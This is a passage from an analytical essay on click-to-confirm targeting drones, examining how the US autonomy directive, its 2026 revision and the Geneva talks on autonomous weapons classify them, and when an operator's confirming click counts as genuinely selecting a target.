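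According to the US government, a confirming click does not by itself show that anyone exercised judgment. But a drone that requires the click is exempt from senior review if it has no autonomous mode. For an autonomous drone, the three senior officials would have to verify that testing had shown that the drone, its screen and its crews' training allowed for appropriate judgment. For a click-to-confirm drone, the armed service developing it must ensure this through its own design work, testing and training. Reflexive approval is a danger mainly in weapons that require an operator's approval, and the senior officials do not have to review those weapons.

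Horowitz would probably answer that the judgment can come before the click. He describes a future air-to-air missile that uses a computer vision algorithm to look for its target after launch, when nobody can recall it. In his view, human judgment is still present because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator decided to launch. By the same reasoning, a commander who has studied a Russian convoy and sends drones against it has already exercised judgment, so a quick click at the end does no harm.

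This works if somebody knew about the target before the flight, as Lipa and Bober more or less did with the warehouse at Borysivka. It works less well when a crew flies along a road looking for whatever the detector finds. The commander has judged that the road is worth searching, but nobody has yet looked at the truck that the detector puts a box around, and it might be an ambulance. The crew can judge that truck only after the box appears and before the click. Horowitz himself thinks that autonomous weapons are easier to justify against ships and aircraft than against individual people, whom a machine would have to recognize as combatants.

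In its 2020 commentaries, the United States proposed factors for deciding when a person may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a lawful target. They include how consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones, whether the person gives its output appropriate weight alongside other information, and how urgent the decision is. Makers seldom publish false-alarm rates, so accuracy is hard for outsiders to check. The system's design can create some of the urgency, since a detector with a short recognition range leaves the operator only seconds to decide, even about a truck that poses no threat.

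### What the screen has to show

The Department of Defense also sets rules for the interface, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly indicating which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must give transparent feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2012 version, as quoted in the 2018 working paper, required only that the interface be readily understandable, without the example about dividing up the actions.

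The screen in the intercepted Ukrainian video, with its confirmation prompt and its "Attacking" message, might meet much of this. But these rules concern whether the operator understands the machine, and an operator can understand it perfectly while knowing very little about the object in the box. None specifically requires the screen to show the detector's score, an enlarged picture of the object or the things the detector left unmarked, and none sets a minimum time for the decision.

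*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, because an operator with less time can end up approving targets without assessing them. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. In the intercepted video, about six seconds passed between the prompt and the attack, so even that attack might have met the requirement. A minimum time would give the operator a chance to look at the target but would not ensure that he does.

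The directive's general requirements also depend on the people who carry them out. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten come from more than 300 AI projects and some were at an early stage, so the results do not give a failure rate for the department. But they make it risky to assume that ordinary procedures will catch a confirmation screen that encourages operators to click reflexively.

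### The revision ordered in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the document. The doctrine says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and describes an expected move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. On a drone, the move to human monitoring would replace the "confirm" button with a "cancel" button, which would make the weapon autonomous under the directive.

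The doctrine is more cautious elsewhere, warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require it. Horowitz had complained a year earlier that senior officials kept citing a human-in-the-loop rule that did not exist.

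President Trump then signed an order to revise Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews afterwards. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone with only a "cancel" button could meet that definition while its link held. The memorandum does not define target selection.

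The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Meanwhile, it has been planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists include work on career fields, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, but none concerns the directive. Until a new version appears, the 2023 definitions are the best guide to how the department would classify a click-to-confirm drone.

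In Just Security, Tan suggests that a new version of the directive should define "specific target group" more tightly. He gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Clicking on a box largely avoids this problem because the operator approves one visible object moments before the attack.

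Tan also wants the directive to cover AI systems that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. The directive's definitions classify weapons, but software may influence the choice of target long before anyone launches a weapon. A drone whose pilot marks a vehicle by hand is semi-autonomous even if software such as Ukraine's Avengers found the vehicle first. Neither of Tan's proposals would settle whether a detector that identifies a potential target has partly selected it.

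## How international proposals treat a target confirmed by a person

A drone that attacks only after a person confirms the target probably falls outside the category of lethal autonomous weapons that the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been trying to describe in Geneva. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the treaty restricts or bans conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and that it has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war already apply to them.

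In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts had to draft the possible contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be legally binding. They met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026.

### The three verbs and the click

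The chair's characterisation, as the legal scholar Sari (2026) quotes it, covers weapons and technological components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". Delegates were debating almost exactly these words on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. Pakistan's delegate stressed that the characterisation only determines which weapons the later prohibitions and restrictions apply to, and bans nothing by itself.

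In a click-to-confirm drone, the software identifies the target, and the person's click does not change that. Delegates still argued for much of 2025 about whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes a version that mentioned only selecting and engaging. Its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the chair then restored "identify" and added a clause to address fears that the word would narrow the category. Those fears were reasonable, because a weapon must perform every listed function to count as autonomous, so each added verb excludes some weapons.

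South Africa proposed the phrase "positively identify" to add certainty, but the wording might have left some unreliable weapons outside the rules. A detector that reports only how much an object resembles a truck arguably does not positively identify anything.

The operator's click matters when a proposal uses the word "select". An operator who accepts one of three boxes drawn by the detector has selected a target in the ordinary sense. If the detector draws only one box, the operator still decides whether to attack, but the detector has already narrowed the choice to one object.

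The software also carries out most of the engagement, but it cannot begin until the operator clicks. That requirement probably takes the drone outside the category. Italy's delegate said that an autonomous weapon performs all three functions "without further human intervention" once somebody has activated it. France's delegate said that if a human does the targeting, the weapon falls under existing law and not the new text.

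"Intervention" is a weak requirement, because a click counts as one if the attack cannot happen without it, whether or not the operator looked at the target. An earlier version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", which also covers a click between identifying and engaging the target.

Under the August draft, a weapon stays in the category if people have only set out potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". An operator who clicks on a box around one truck seems to have determined a specific target.

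According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained hours before the group adopted the report that a specific group of targets is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a formation they have identified. The US directive gives a similar example. The chair was talking about groups, but if the same standard applies to a single truck, it raises the same doubt as the US definition about whether the operator or the software identified the target.

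### A drone that can also attack without the click

The wording changed during the final week. By 4 September, the characterisation covered any system that "is capable of" the three functions, and the chair stated for the record that neither the system's design purpose nor the weapon's primary function mattered. The adopted paragraph may differ from the August draft in other details.

A drone that cannot attack until a person clicks to confirm the target is still outside the category. But if a customer can switch off that step, as Scaleout says its customers can, the drone is capable of attacking without confirmation and would seem to count as autonomous, even if an army always left the step on. The same drone could avoid senior review under the US directive, where the requirement depends on intended use.

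The exclusion for chosen targets complicates this because it applies "when" personnel determine the target. A government could argue that a drone with both modes is outside the category on every flight where the operator has to click. The chair's statement that capability governs the whole paragraph counts against this argument, but he did not discuss weapons with two modes. States would also have to agree on whether a drone is "capable of" something it could do only after a software update.

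### What delegations cut, and how others judged it

On 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph under which, in its December 2025 version, states were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" and that "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to work with the rest.

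Further cuts followed, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames on "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also requires compliance only with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Türkiye, too, had objected to the broader wording. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment in particular.

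Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. Austria, which wants a treaty, also complained at a preparatory meeting later that month of "partly fundamental changes" that a few unnamed delegations had introduced at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, the chair called the report "a monumental result", and Britain, China and Russia welcomed it. Russia added that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

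Even Human Rights Watch thought the text was good enough to start negotiations. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That is a majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations, without success. Early on 21 November, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots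 called the agreement a "watered-down mandate".

The new mandate gives states until 2028 to decide how to treat a weapon whose target a person has confirmed. They can change the characterisation, since the August draft let them include or exclude types of system later.

### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has defined an autonomous weapon more briefly, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After activating it, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The operator of a click-to-confirm drone normally knows the target, the place, and the time to within a few seconds, so the drone would usually fall outside the ICRC's definition too.

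The ICRC is stricter about earlier and vaguer choices. In August it asked for the phrase "group of specific targets", because "specific group of targets" might let someone choose tanks in general and leave the weapon to find them. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama supported the change, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. Russia rejected it. The chair kept his own wording, but his spoken explanation met much of the ICRC's concern by putting on record that choosing only a class of targets does not take a weapon out of the category.

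In its working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limiting the rest to military objectives "by nature". These are objects that are military however they are used, such as tanks. A civilian van becomes a military objective only if someone uses it for military purposes, such as carrying ammunition.

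Under the ICRC's proposals, a drone with ZIR's detector would not be allowed to attack infantry, cars or minivans autonomously, although the detector recognises all three. If an operator must click to confirm the target, these limits do not apply. The drone could then be lawful, and the operator may use it to attack soldiers and military vans under the ordinary laws of war.

Having an operator confirm each target does not fully answer the objections of those who support a ban on targeting people. Sri Lanka's delegate warned of "digital dehumanization". The Holy See's delegate quoted Pope Leo XIV, who holds that moral judgment involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. A detector reduces a soldier to a class label whether or not an operator then confirms the target. Confirmation meets the objection only if the operator makes the moral judgment that the software cannot make.

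### Whether a nominal act should exempt a weapon

Several governments want the new rules to cover only weapons that can select a target without human action. China fears that a vague text would cover missiles and other weapons that have existed for decades and that international law already regulates. Brazil, which wants a broader text, agrees that the exclusion for weapons whose target a person has chosen was meant to exempt existing "fire and forget" missiles. Türkiye made its support conditional on keeping the exclusion in full. Ukraine's delegate argued that rules have to fit the realities of war, because they will work only if states are ready to accept them.

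India's delegate also distinguished "nominal input" from input that removes a weapon's autonomy. But he counted naming potential targets as nominal and determining a specific target as enough to remove autonomy. On this view, clicking on a particular truck is more than nominal input, however little thought the person gives it.

If a rule covers only drones that can attack without a person's confirmation, an inspector can test whether a drone will attack without a click. But a manufacturer could easily avoid the rule by adding a confirmation button to an autonomous drone, even if crews pressed it for every target the drone proposed. To prevent this, the drafters would have to define a word such as "determines" to require more than pressing the button, and specify how much more.

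An earlier draft also covered weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation", so a nominal act would not have exempted a weapon. This is according to Stop Killer Robots, which found the wording useful and close to the scope the ICRC had proposed. The phrase was gone by December 2025. The main argument for it is that people, not machines, have the legal duty to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. An operator who confirms a target by reflex has done none of this. The African states made a related point in August, when they asked that human judgment come before control and inform it.

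Whether an act is "nominal" depends on what the operator does, but the characterisation describes what the weapon can do. The same drone would fall outside the category when one operator studies the truck and inside it when another clicks without looking. A government buying the drone could not tell which rules would apply. Drafters could look for signs of a nominal act in the machine, such as how long it gives the operator to decide, but this, like ARI's five-second rule, would not show whether the operator looked.

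The governments that criticised the exclusion in August were mostly worried about people choosing targets too long before an attack. Brazil described a munition that is sent after a specific target and searches for it for hours or days while circumstances change. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland called the existing sentence a loophole because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. An operator who confirms a machine-proposed target does so seconds before the attack and for one visible object, so the confirmation would easily meet Brazil's condition even if the operator barely looked.

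Exempting click-to-confirm drones from rules on autonomous weapons would also exempt them from some relevant safeguards. The December 2025 draft called for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, but only for autonomous weapons. Automation bias can also affect whether a person confirms an attack by a click-to-confirm drone, and so whether the attack goes ahead. States could apply both safeguards to any weapon that proposes targets, whether or not they call it autonomous, without having to define when a person's confirmation is only nominal.

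## When accepting a proposed box counts as selecting a target

Under both the US directive and the Geneva text, a confirming click probably counts as a human choice of target even if the operator never examined what was in the box. Whether he selected the target in a sense that makes the attack his own decision is a different question. The argument that he did is short:

1. To select a target is to pick out one object for attack.
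2. The confirming click commits force to one object, and no attack happens without it.
3. Therefore the person who clicks selects the target.

The history of the British Brimstone missile lends this argument some support. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe a mode in which the missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" designated by its operator. The operator has to be convinced that the area contains valid targets, but the missile determines which of them to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a "missing link" in the chain of decisions there. An early version had only this mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. A confirming click likewise puts a person at the point where the weapon goes from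 searching an area to attacking one object.

### Whether the premises hold

A click-to-confirm drone cannot attack without a click, but that does not show that the person clicking selects the target. An attack also depends on the armourer who fits the warhead, and nobody thinks the armourer selects the target. The click is more specific, because it releases force against one particular object. But a clerk who stamps arrest warrants also deals with one person at a time, and no arrest happens without his stamp. If he never reads the warrants, he is only permitting the arrest of people the police chose.

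Gubrud, a physicist who wants limits on autonomous weapons, asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) whether selection could amount to a system reporting some targets and "getting a 'Go'". He thought that human control is not meaningful if operators just approve what the machine has decided. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, raises a similar concern that "human control" could mean as little as pressing a button. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz offered Gubrud a different test, whether a human has decided to engage the particular targets. This sounds more favourable to counting a click as selection, but it leaves open whether the click amounts to a decision.

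The other premise equates selecting a target with picking out an object. Sari, an international lawyer, starts from the dictionary definition of selecting as choosing between alternatives. He takes this to require alternatives, criteria for telling them apart and a decision. The alternatives can be courses of action as well as objects, so an operator shown a single box can still choose between attacking and not attacking. The requirement for criteria is harder to meet. An operator who accepts every box has alternatives and makes a decision, but relies entirely on the detector's criteria.

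The main objection to the argument builds on this by distinguishing between picking out an object and judging that it is a target. Someone who takes a mushroom from a basket that a friend has sorted picks out the mushroom, but the friend judged it safe to eat. Selecting a target seems to include both steps, because a truck is a legitimate target only if it is a military objective. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify this. Sari argues that the duty attaches to the particular object and lasts until somebody has identified it. If the detector's label replaced the operator's own judgment, the operator picked out an object but left the software to determine whether it was a target.

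Someone who thinks the click counts as selection can answer that the operator adopts the detector's judgment, as the cook adopts the friend's. People often rely on each other's judgments and remain responsible for what they do. Breaking selection into its parts helps show whether this answer works.

### Five parts of a selection

Selecting a target is a long process in NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it. Staff find possible targets, nominate some, gather more information, check that attacking them would be lawful and approve a final list. Just before attacking, the crew must still establish that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a faster procedure, with the same criteria applied less formally.

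Five parts are enough to describe targeting in a drone attack that lasts seconds. Finding is noticing that something is there. Classifying is judging what kind of thing it is. Nominating is putting it forward as a candidate for attack. Choosing is settling on that object rather than another object or no attack. Authorising is releasing the attack on it.

In the machine-proposed design, the detector finds and classifies an object. It also nominates the object as a target, because its makers chose which classes of things to attack and somebody set the threshold above which a box appears. Gubrud points out that any such threshold must be below complete certainty, or the weapon would never hit anything. The operator's click always authorises the attack, but it is disputed whether the operator also chose the object.

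Such a drone has no separate step for checking that an attack would be lawful. NATO staff make this check between nominating a target and approving it, but with the drone it happens only if the operator makes it while choosing a target. The label "military truck" does not establish that an attack would be lawful, since the truck may be a field ambulance or its crew may have surrendered. Sari describes how Israel's Harpy munition compares a radar's emissions with a library of hostile signatures and treats a match as both validation and approval. An operator who clicks on every box treats the detector's matches as validation and approval too.

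Breaking selection into steps also shows that some disagreements about the word are shallower than they look. In 2015 the ICRC defined selecting a target broadly enough to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. By that definition, the detector does much of the selecting. Britain distinguished detection from selection in 2018, which would let a detector do its whole job without selecting anything. The US definition has also changed. The 2012 directive, as quoted by Gubrud, defined selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which describes an operator's click better than today's "identification" does. Diplomats could agree on any of these definitions without knowing whether a person had checked the truck.

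### Choosing from a list and approving one target

The roboticist Noel Sharkey divided human control into levels that treat these two tasks differently. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted them from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
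3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack without a person.

Sharkey's wording implies that a person offered a list of targets chooses one, but a person who clicks to accept a single proposed target only approves the program's selection. He considers choosing from a list potentially acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate about each candidate. He rejects outright the practice of approving a single target, citing an experiment with missile operators as evidence that it leads people to trust the computer and stop looking for contrary information.

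A click-to-confirm drone can move between levels 2 and 3 within one flight. If three trucks are on the road, the operator chooses from a list, but if two turn off, he has only one target to approve. Changing the detection threshold can have the same effect. Raising it can leave him with one box to approve instead of two to choose from. Lowering it until a woodpile also gets a box would give him a list to choose from, but hardly more control.

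The number of boxes is therefore only a rough guide to whether the operator deliberates, which is Sharkey's concern. He worries about ranked lists because people tend to take the top entry. If the purple marks in the Azov footage show the software's ranking, an operator who always clicks on purple is in practice approving a single target, however many green boxes surround it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use nearly the same levels, but the level they require depends on the situation. They argue that a human must play three roles for control to be meaningful rather than a formality. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops the weapon when it malfunctions and would hit civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person ensures that somebody can be held criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes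 a decision that affects somebody's life.

An operator who clicks by reflex fails in the first of these roles, because he cannot catch a mistake in a box he has not examined. He does better as an attractor of blame, since a log would show who clicked. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and he could truthfully say he did not know the truck was an ambulance. He fills the moral role only in a thin sense, because the human intention behind the death was to attack whatever was in the box.

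Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require a person to pick the target or at least choose it from a machine's suggestions. They would let a person approve a single machine-selected target only in exceptions that states have agreed on. One possible exception is an attack on a target that people chose when planning the mission, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Another is a setting without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, where the operator can still check whether anyone has surrendered or is wounded.

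On this approach, clicking on the only box can be enough if people chose that target before the flight, but the same click does not meet the default if the crew are searching for whatever turns up. This seems right, and it suggests that we cannot tell from the screen alone whether accepting a box counts as selecting a target.

### Six cases

The cases below vary what the operator does before he authorises the attack. In each one, the attack cannot happen without him.

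| Case | Who finds and classifies the object | Who nominates it | What the operator or gunner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, yes or no | Software | Software | Attack it or not |
| Five boxes | Software | Software | Attack one of five, or none |
| One box and a free cursor | Software, for the boxed object | Software, for the boxed object | Attack it, attack something else he can see, or neither |
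| One box, shown one second before he must decide | Software | Software | Attack it or not, almost without looking |
| A box that snaps onto a tank he has already chosen | Operator | Operator | Check that the box is on the right tank |
| A human spotter calls out a tank | Spotter | Spotter | Attack it or not |

Contrary to Sharkey's wording, a person can select a target even when the software proposes only one. The operator selects the truck if he looks at it and concludes that it is a target, because he could have concluded that it wasn't. If he clicks because a box has appeared, he has only authorised the software's proposal.

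Showing the operator five boxes instead of one gives him more choice, but it doesn't necessarily make him judge whether any of them contains a military target. He might pick the nearest of five trucks, or the easiest to hit, and trust the software that all five are military. If all five are actually delivery vans, his choice only determines which van the drone hits. More boxes also leave him less time to check each one. If five appear five seconds before impact, as could happen with a short-range detector, he has one second for each.

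A free cursor makes it easier for an operator to reject a proposed box. If he can only accept or reject the box, rejecting it may waste the drone, because the link is fading and there will be no second pass. With a cursor, he can reject the box and still attack the vehicle beside it. Accepting the box is then better evidence that he wanted to attack the boxed vehicle, but only if he looked at the other one.

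An operator who sees the box only one second before the decision has to rely on what Sharkey calls automatic reasoning, the fast kind people use for routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. It suppresses doubt, favours whatever is suggested and ignores missing evidence. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks like an enemy until a quick look around shows that he is shooting a wolf hunting his goats. One second doesn't give the operator time to look around. If the operator had never seen the man before the box appeared, accepting the box does not count as selecting him in any meaningful sense.

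One second can be enough, however, if the operator has already watched the man for a minute. The relevant period is all the time the operator has had to study the object, and the box may appear at the beginning or end of that period. The pilot in the intercepted Ukrainian video, for instance, had been watching the approach well before the prompt appeared.

When the operator in the one-second case resolved earlier to accept any box that appeared on that road, he chose only a class of objects. The US directive and the chair of the Geneva talks both treat choosing a class as leaving the individual target unselected, and it would be odd to apply a looser standard to the moral question.

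When the box snaps onto a tank that the operator has already picked out, he clearly selected the target. With his click, he only tells the drone which tank he means, and all he has left to check is that the box has not landed on a neighbouring vehicle. Yet someone watching only the screen might see the same thing as in the one-second case, a box and then a click.

### The human spotter

Gunners have long relied on other people's cues. A spotter calls out a tank, the gunner turns towards it and fires, and nobody objects that the gunner neither found nor classified the tank. Someone who thinks that accepting a proposed box counts as selecting a target can ask why relying on a detector should be any worse.

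Reliabilism, a respectable theory of knowledge, supports this reply. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. If a spotter and a detector are right equally often, the gunner has equally good reason to believe either. Armies could hardly function if every soldier had to establish every fact himself.

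A detector's reliability depends on where a unit uses it. Suppose that a detector marks 95 per cent of military trucks with a box and mistakenly marks 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a road with 100 military and 900 civilian trucks, it will draw 95 correct boxes and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of its boxes will be on civilian trucks. On a road that carries only military traffic, the same detector will make no mistakes of this kind. A spotter who knows that the road leads to a market can take this into account, but neither a detector that processes only the image nor an operator who sees only the box can do so.

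The analogy also obscures a change in who has judged the target. When a spotter calls out a tank, a person has looked at it and judged that it is a target. The gunner can fire without judging it again, and the attack still rests on the spotter's selection. So the example shows only that the person who fires need not be the one who selects the target. If a detector replaces the spotter and the gunner behaves exactly as before, nobody makes the judgment that the spotter used to make.

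Even when another person cues the target, the person who fires usually still does some of the work of identifying it. Sari reports that NATO doctrine requires a crew to positively identify a target before attacking it, even though other people have already validated and approved it.

A gunner can also ask a spotter what the vehicle was doing, and the spotter might volunteer that it looked abandoned. A detector gives only a class label and perhaps a score. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, would require weapons to explain their suggestions in terms users can understand, but concede this is difficult with neural networks. In a later article, they add that machines make mistakes no person would make, such as taking a turtle for a rifle. A gunner who knows roughly when a tired spotter is likely to be wrong may have no idea what will fool a detector.

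Even so, a detector may well be more accurate than an exhausted spotter looking through smoke, and in that case using one could save lives. The analogy holds best for finding objects and classifying them by appearance. It fails for judging whether a particular object may be attacked. The detector was not built to make that judgment, so a person somewhere in the chain has to make it.

### Four conditions for acceptance to be selection

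The cases suggest that an operator who accepts a proposed box has selected the target only when four conditions are met. He has his own grounds for accepting the box, he has a real power to refuse it, he has enough time to use that power, and he would have decided differently if the box had been on the wrong object.

The operator's grounds for accepting a box can be any evidence, other than the box itself, that the object is a target. He might recognise a gun barrel in the picture, or know from a reconnaissance flight that a tank is parked behind that barn. His grounds don't have to be sufficient on their own, since the detector can rightly add to his confidence. Without any grounds of his own, he can be right only by relying on the detector or by luck. Devitt makes a similar point with the example of a combatant who correctly takes a man for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is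 treating him. The combatant's reason is poor because the organisation treats fighters too.

An operator with a working "cancel" button has a real power to refuse only if he can reject a box without punishment and his unit treats a wasted drone as an acceptable result. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre describes an operator whose superiors expect him to give permission without delay. He is insubordinate if he acts too slowly, but he breaks the laws of war if he considers too little. The post concludes that robots would then effectively make some lethal decisions, and that soldiers would be responsible for actions that are not their own.

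The time an operator needs to judge a proposed target depends on the object and on what he already knows, so no fixed number of seconds is always enough. A glance may be enough for a tank he has followed for ten minutes, but five seconds may be too few to tell who is inside a van he has never seen, and the video may never show it, however long he watches.

The last condition comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which Devitt applies to soldiers. In her example, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data indicating that civilians are walking in front of the building the crew is about to attack. By coincidence, civilians really are there. The crew's belief is true, and they have good reason for it because the feed is usually reliable. But they would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty, so on Nozick's account they do not know it.

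The operator meets the condition if he would not have clicked had the object not been a legitimate target, and would have clicked had it been one. Without the second requirement, an operator who rejected every box would meet the condition without judging anything.

The condition has to concern what the operator would have done if a box had been wrong, because only then does a careful operator act differently from somebody who clicks by reflex. Comparing attacks with and without the operator can miss this difference. Gubrud observes that a weapon that only needs a "Go" could readily be modified to do without it. If the modified drone attacked the same trucks as before, the operator would seem to have made no difference, but a careful operator will also approve every box on a day when the detector makes no mistakes.

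Trainers could estimate this by putting wrong boxes into a simulator and recording how often crews reject them. On the road with 95 correct boxes and 45 wrong ones, a crew that accepted everything would attack 45 civilian trucks, 32 per cent of the trucks it attacked. A crew that rejected four in five wrong boxes and one in 20 correct ones would attack nine civilian trucks and about 90 military ones, so the civilian share would fall to 9 per cent. A crew that rejected one box in 20 regardless of what is in it would leave the share at 32 per cent.

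The hardest thing to settle is which mistakes the operator must be able to notice. Nobody could expect him to tell a perfect inflatable tank from a real one. But if he only had to notice mistakes visible on his own screen, a blurred picture would make the condition easier to meet, because it would show fewer of them. A better standard is that he must be able to notice the mistakes the detector is likely to make in that place, such as confusing a delivery lorry with a military one. If the video is too poor to reveal those mistakes, an operator who relies on it alone cannot select a target with that drone, however conscientious he is.

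Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, arrived at a similar list from a more permissive starting point. They require informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with a trained operator. The first two requirements roughly match the need for grounds, but the list does not explicitly require that the operator would have rejected a wrong target. Sharkey's five conditions for meaningful control include time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. A drone that loses its link after the lock fails the second of these conditions even if the pilot marked the target by hand. This is a serious loss of control, but it happens after the selection, so it cannot show that the pilot did not select the target.

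### Whether ordinary strikes would fail as well

One objection to the four conditions is that many human attacks would not meet them either. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates and never sees what is there. A private who refuses an order to shoot risks a court martial. An infantryman who turns a corner and meets an armed man has less than a second to decide. If none of these people select their targets, the conditions seem too strict for war, and it would be unfair to apply them only to people who work with detectors.

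The artillery crew does not select the target and does not need to, because an observer or a staff officer has selected it. The conditions apply to that person. The same is true for most soldiers who fire on somebody else's order. Only one person in the chain needs to meet all four conditions for the object that the weapon hits. When a machine proposes the target, the operator is often the only person who sees the object before the attack, so if he does not meet the conditions, nobody does.

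The infantryman's case is different because nobody else has selected the man in front of him. He has seen the weapon, which gives him his own grounds to fire, and he might well have held his fire if he had seen a child instead. If he would have shot at anyone who came round the corner, it is fair to say that he reacted and did not select. That may be excusable in somebody about to be shot, but a drone operator a few kilometres away is rarely in the same danger.

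The legal standard is less strict. It requires only what is feasible, and an operator with one second could argue that looking at the truck was not feasible. But whoever bought and configured the drone may have caused the time shortage. Counting the one-second click as a selection because the operator could do nothing more would reward the army for buying a system that makes judgment impossible.

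Some human attacks would fail the conditions. If an officer signs a list of 50 targets that he has not read, and nobody below him examines them either, no one has selected those targets in the full sense. It is not clear that this counts against the conditions, since people already criticise officers who sign without reading.

A more awkward objection is that a careless selection is still a selection. Somebody who grabs the first shirt on the rack has selected a shirt. By the same reasoning, an operator who clicks without looking has selected a target, and it seems perverse to say that his carelessness means he didn't. Both ordinary English usage and the US directive support this objection.

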